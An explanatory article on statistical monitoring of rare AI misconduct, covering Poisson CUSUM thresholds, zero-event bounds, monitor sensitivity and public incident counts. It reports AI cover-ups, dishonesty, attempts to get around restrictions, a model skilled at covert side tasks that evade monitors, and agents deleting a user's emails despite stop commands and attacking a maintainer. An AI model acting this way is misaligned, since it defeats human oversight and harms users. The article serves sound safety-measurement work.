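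One alternative is to chart the number of transcripts between one event and the next. The average gap is a million, and gaps shrink when the rate rises. Three-standard-deviation limits fail here too, because the standard deviation of these gaps is as large as their mean and the lower limit is again negative. The team has to set the limit from the probability of a short gap:

P(gap shorter than x) = 1 − exp(−px),

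where p is the event rate. For one false alarm in 740 events, the chart should signal at a gap below about 1,350 transcripts. If the rate jumped to one in 1,000, the next gap would be that short 74% of the time. A doubling of the rate is another matter. It would take about 370 events to produce such a gap, or 185 million transcripts, because the chart looks at each gap alone and forgets the others.

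### One in a million, doubled

A Poisson CUSUM accumulates the evidence, as the CUSUM for unsafe answers did. (The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events that occur at a constant average rate.) If c events occur in the next n transcripts, the chart updates its sum to

S = max( 0, S + c × log(λ₁/λ₀) − n × (λ₁ − λ₀) ),

where λ₀ is the old rate and λ₁ the rate the team wants to detect. For a doubling from one to two in a million, each event adds 0.693 and every million transcripts subtract 1. Busy and quiet days need no special treatment, because the subtraction follows usage and not the calendar.

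After the doubling, the sum gains an average of 2 × 0.693 − 1, or 0.386, per million transcripts. With a threshold of h = 5, the simple estimate of the delay is 5/0.386, or about 13 million transcripts and 26 events. An exact calculation gives 11 million transcripts and 22 events, which takes 220 days at 50,000 transcripts a day or 11 days at a million a day.

The same exact calculation gives one false alarm per 589 million transcripts, or one every 32 years at the slower pace, which is stricter than most teams need. Lowering h to 3.3 raises the rate to about one per 100 million transcripts and shortens the delay to 6.7 million transcripts.

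These thresholds are on the log scale. Some Poisson charts add 1 for each event instead of 0.693 and subtract 1.44 per million transcripts. On that scale, h = 5 gives a false alarm every 116 million transcripts, five times as often as h = 5 on the log scale. A team that copies a threshold therefore also has to copy its scale.

The usual shortcuts for setting a CUSUM threshold work badly when incidents occur about once per million transcripts. The general guarantee is an average run length (ARL) of at least eʰ observations before a false alarm. With h = 5 and each transcript as an observation, that is 148 transcripts, which is too low a bound to be useful. Handbook tables for normal data overstate the ARL. In batches of a million transcripts, the incident count has a mean and a standard deviation of 1. For a one-sided chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5, the tables give an average of one false alarm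 every 930 batches, but with Poisson counts the figure is about 270.

Even an exact Poisson calculation gives the wrong false-alarm rate if events cluster. Suppose cover-ups come in pairs, perhaps because one user's faulty set-up provokes the behaviour twice, while the overall rate stays at one in a million. The log-scale chart with h = 5 then gives a false alarm every 76 million transcripts instead of every 589 million. A team should therefore set its threshold by simulation. It needs to simulate only the gaps between events and the size of each cluster, drawn to resemble those in its own logs. A few thousand simulated histories with no change in the underlying rate show how often a given threshold would be crossed by chance.

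A simulation still needs a baseline rate, and "below one in a million" gives only an upper bound. Three events in three million transcripts are compatible with any rate from 0.2 to 2.9 per million. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 100 events.

### What zero events can rule out

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

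p = 3/n,

which is the 95% upper bound on the rate after zero events, often called the rule of three. Zero cover-ups in one million transcripts would leave an upper bound of three in a million. A model with an unchanged rate of one in a million would produce that clean record 37% of the time, so it would be poor evidence of improvement. It takes three million clean transcripts to bring the bound down to one in a million.

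Anthropic also published ceilings on the rates of more common kinds of misconduct, based on the same monitoring of internal use. The table shows how much data each kind would need if its true rate equaled its ceiling.

| Behaviour | Published ceiling | Clean sample needed to bring the bound down to the ceiling | Average sample to detect a doubling (h = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around restrictions | 0.01% of completions | 30,000 | 110,000 |
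| Clearly dishonest behaviour | 0.0002% of completions | 1.5 million | 5.5 million |
| Clear cover-ups | One in a million transcripts | 3 million | 11 million |

A rate per completion differs from a rate per transcript because a completion is one response by the model, and a transcript can contain many. If transcripts average 50 completions and none contains more than one dishonest act, two dishonest acts per million completions equals 100 per million transcripts. A chart that switched units would then show a fiftyfold change even if the model had not changed.

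The first row is the most practical for a team to chart. Judging by the ceilings, attempts to get around restrictions may be about 50 times as common as clear dishonesty, so a chart of them could detect a doubling in days instead of months. Teams can only guess whether the rarer, worse behaviour would rise too, and Anthropic warns that cover-ups may be more frequent in settings where they are a more obvious option.

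### When the monitor changes

A monitor makes the same two kinds of error as a judge, and for rare events the formula given earlier simplifies to

measured rate ≈ s × true rate + f,

where s is the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real events it catches) and f is its rate of false flags. Suppose the true rate of cover-ups is two per million throughout. The old monitor catches 40% of them and raises 0.2 false flags per million transcripts. The team then installs a better one, which catches 90% with the same rate of false flags.

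| Monitor | Measured rate per million | Corrected rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.0 | (1.0 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2.0 |
| New | 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2.0 | (2.0 − 0.2)/0.9 = 2.0 |

The measured rate doubles even though the model has not changed. A CUSUM on the raw counts would signal after about 11 million transcripts, just as it would if the model had got worse.

A drop in a monitor's sensitivity can hide a real increase in incidents. If the true rate doubles from one to two per million while sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%, the monitor detects 0.8 per million both times. This is a realistic concern for cover-ups, because a model that conceals its actions better lowers the monitor's sensitivity. In tests before internal release, Anthropic found that an early version of Mythos Preview was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing covert side tasks without a monitor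 flagging them.

False flags are the easier part to fix. If real events occur in one transcript per million, a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 100,000 produces ten false flags for every real event. People can read the 11 flagged transcripts per million and discard the false ones, which brings f close to zero.

To estimate sensitivity, the team can plant known cover-ups among ordinary transcripts and count how many the monitor finds. If the old monitor finds 40 of 100 and the new one finds 90 of 100, the new one should catch 2.25 times as many real events, with a 95% interval from about 1.8 to 2.9. A doubling in the measured count is then no evidence that the model changed. Planted cases are probably more blatant than real ones, though, so the estimated sensitivities may be too high. Running the new monitor over stored transcripts from before the switch avoids the need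 for this correction, provided the way the model hides things hasn't also changed.

The rule of three also depends on the monitor's sensitivity, s, so the upper bound for n transcripts becomes 3/(s × n). If a monitor catches 40% of events and detects none in three million transcripts, the upper bound is 2.5 per million rather than 1 per million.

### Public incident counts

The maintainers of public databases do not control who monitors for incidents. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects media reports of harm or near-harm from AI. Its totals were 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to the AI Index report (Stanford HAI, 2026). If the counts are Poisson, the difference is more than five standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. It is unclear how much of the rise comes from more incidents and how much from changes in how they were collected.

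The database's editor, Daniel Atherton, publishes quarterly roundups of new entries. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 for August to October 2025, and the next edition (Atherton, 2026) lists 108. The numbering implies 109 for February to April 2026, and the roundup for May to July 2026 lists 148. A Shewhart chart based on the first three quarters would have a mean of 106 and an upper limit of 137, so the latest quarter would trigger an alarm.

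Atherton attributes part of the jump to reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, which led him to search local coverage and work backwards. He warns against treating such clusters as frequencies. Fifteen of the new entries concern Kosovo, and without them the quarter has 133 entries, which is within the limit.

Entries also arrive late. Of the first 122 in that batch, only 41 describe incidents dated May to July 2026, and one goes back to January 2020. By incident date, 26 of the 41 are from May, 9 from June and 6 from July. Much of this steep fall is probably due to delay rather than a drop in harm, since the remaining 26 entries in the batch may add some recent cases and later batches will add more. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes the same problem in fraud detection, where confirmed outcomes can arrive months after the decision.

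The standard correction for reporting delay is to divide a recent count by the share of incidents that normally enter the database within the same time. If 40% of a month's incidents enter within two months, a count of 9 after two months suggests a final total of about 22. The AI Incident Database publishes the delay from each incident to its first news report, but the correction also requires the delay from that report to the database entry. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that totals for old years also keep growing, so analysts should compare annual counts taken the same length of time after each year ended.

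The OECD runs a larger and more automated count. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The OECD has used this method since November 2024 and has been reclassifying older events to match. ComplexDiscovery reports that the monitor's count for January 2026 was 435, compared with a six-month average of 326.

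Several features of this method make a monthly total hard to interpret:

- Warnings count as hazards. Half of 16 entries dated September 1 to 16, 2026, on OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) are hazards, including a bank chief's remarks about job losses and a dispute over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin.
- One event can count more than once. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. Two of the September entries, a day apart, seem to describe the same Anthropic disclosure about misuse.
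- Many events can count as one. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry for a study of nearly 700 cases.

The OECD compares its incident counts with the volume of AI news. In the abstract of a conference talk, OECD (2026) reports that the number of incidents is rising while the rate per AI news event is stable, and the monitor's page describes the share as falling. This is good evidence against reading the rising count as a surge in harm. But the volume of AI news doesn't measure how much people use AI. Even if AI causes the same harm as before, the share falls in a month with many product launches and rises when news outlets become more likely to report AI failures.

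### One series with different denominators

The study behind that single entry, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), is the most relevant to safety behaviour. The researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched X for posts with screenshots or shared chats in which an AI system seemed to pursue unwanted goals or conceal what it was doing. They collected 3.4 million posts from between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026, and used a language model to narrow these to 183,420. A second model scored the strength of the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

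The count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the two months using two-sample tests, not a change-point method, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. They also compared the increase with two measures of how much people were posting, but say they have no usage figures. The last two rows of the table therefore assume a growth rate for usage over the four months between the midpoints of the two periods.

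| Denominator | First month | Last month | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 319 | 4.9× |
| Per 10,000 negative posts about AI | 4.3 | 16.6 | 3.9× |
| Per 10,000 posts that passed the first filter | 20.9 | 59.7 | 2.9× |
| Use at the first month's level, if use grew 20% a month | 65 | 154 | 2.4× |
| The same, if use grew 49% a month | 65 | 65 | 1.0× |

The two post-based rows rule out the explanation that people were complaining more about AI in general, but neither measures how often AI agents misbehave per session. If agent use had grown by 49% a month, that growth would account for the whole rise.

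That is fast, but the relevant use is narrower than AI use as a whole. Many of the incidents involve agents with access to files, code or email, and OpenClaw, one of the agent frameworks involved, came out only in November 2025. Use of such agents can grow from almost nothing within the period, so the number of people who use chatbots would be the wrong denominator.

Duplicates matter less here. Even if half the last month's incidents were repeats and none of the first month's were, the count would still have risen about 2.5 times. The scoring threshold could matter more, since 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum needed to count. If users had started to post fuller screenshots, similar behaviour that used to score 4 would now count. The share of filtered posts that reached the threshold tripled, but worse behaviour and better evidence could explain that equally well.

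Matching the rise to a particular model would be harder still. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list nine launches of models or agent tools between November and March, so any break a change-point method found would probably fall within a few weeks of one of them. The incidents do show that such behaviour happens outside laboratories. In one, an agent bulk-deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. In another, an agent published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

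An outsider could run the Poisson CUSUM if developers published the monthly number of confirmed events, the number of agent sessions monitored (the missing denominator), and the monitor's version and measured sensitivity. Absolute counts are a poor substitute for rates at this scale. At one cover-up per million transcripts, a service with a billion transcripts a month would produce about 1,000 cover-ups, and that count could double with traffic even if the model did not change.
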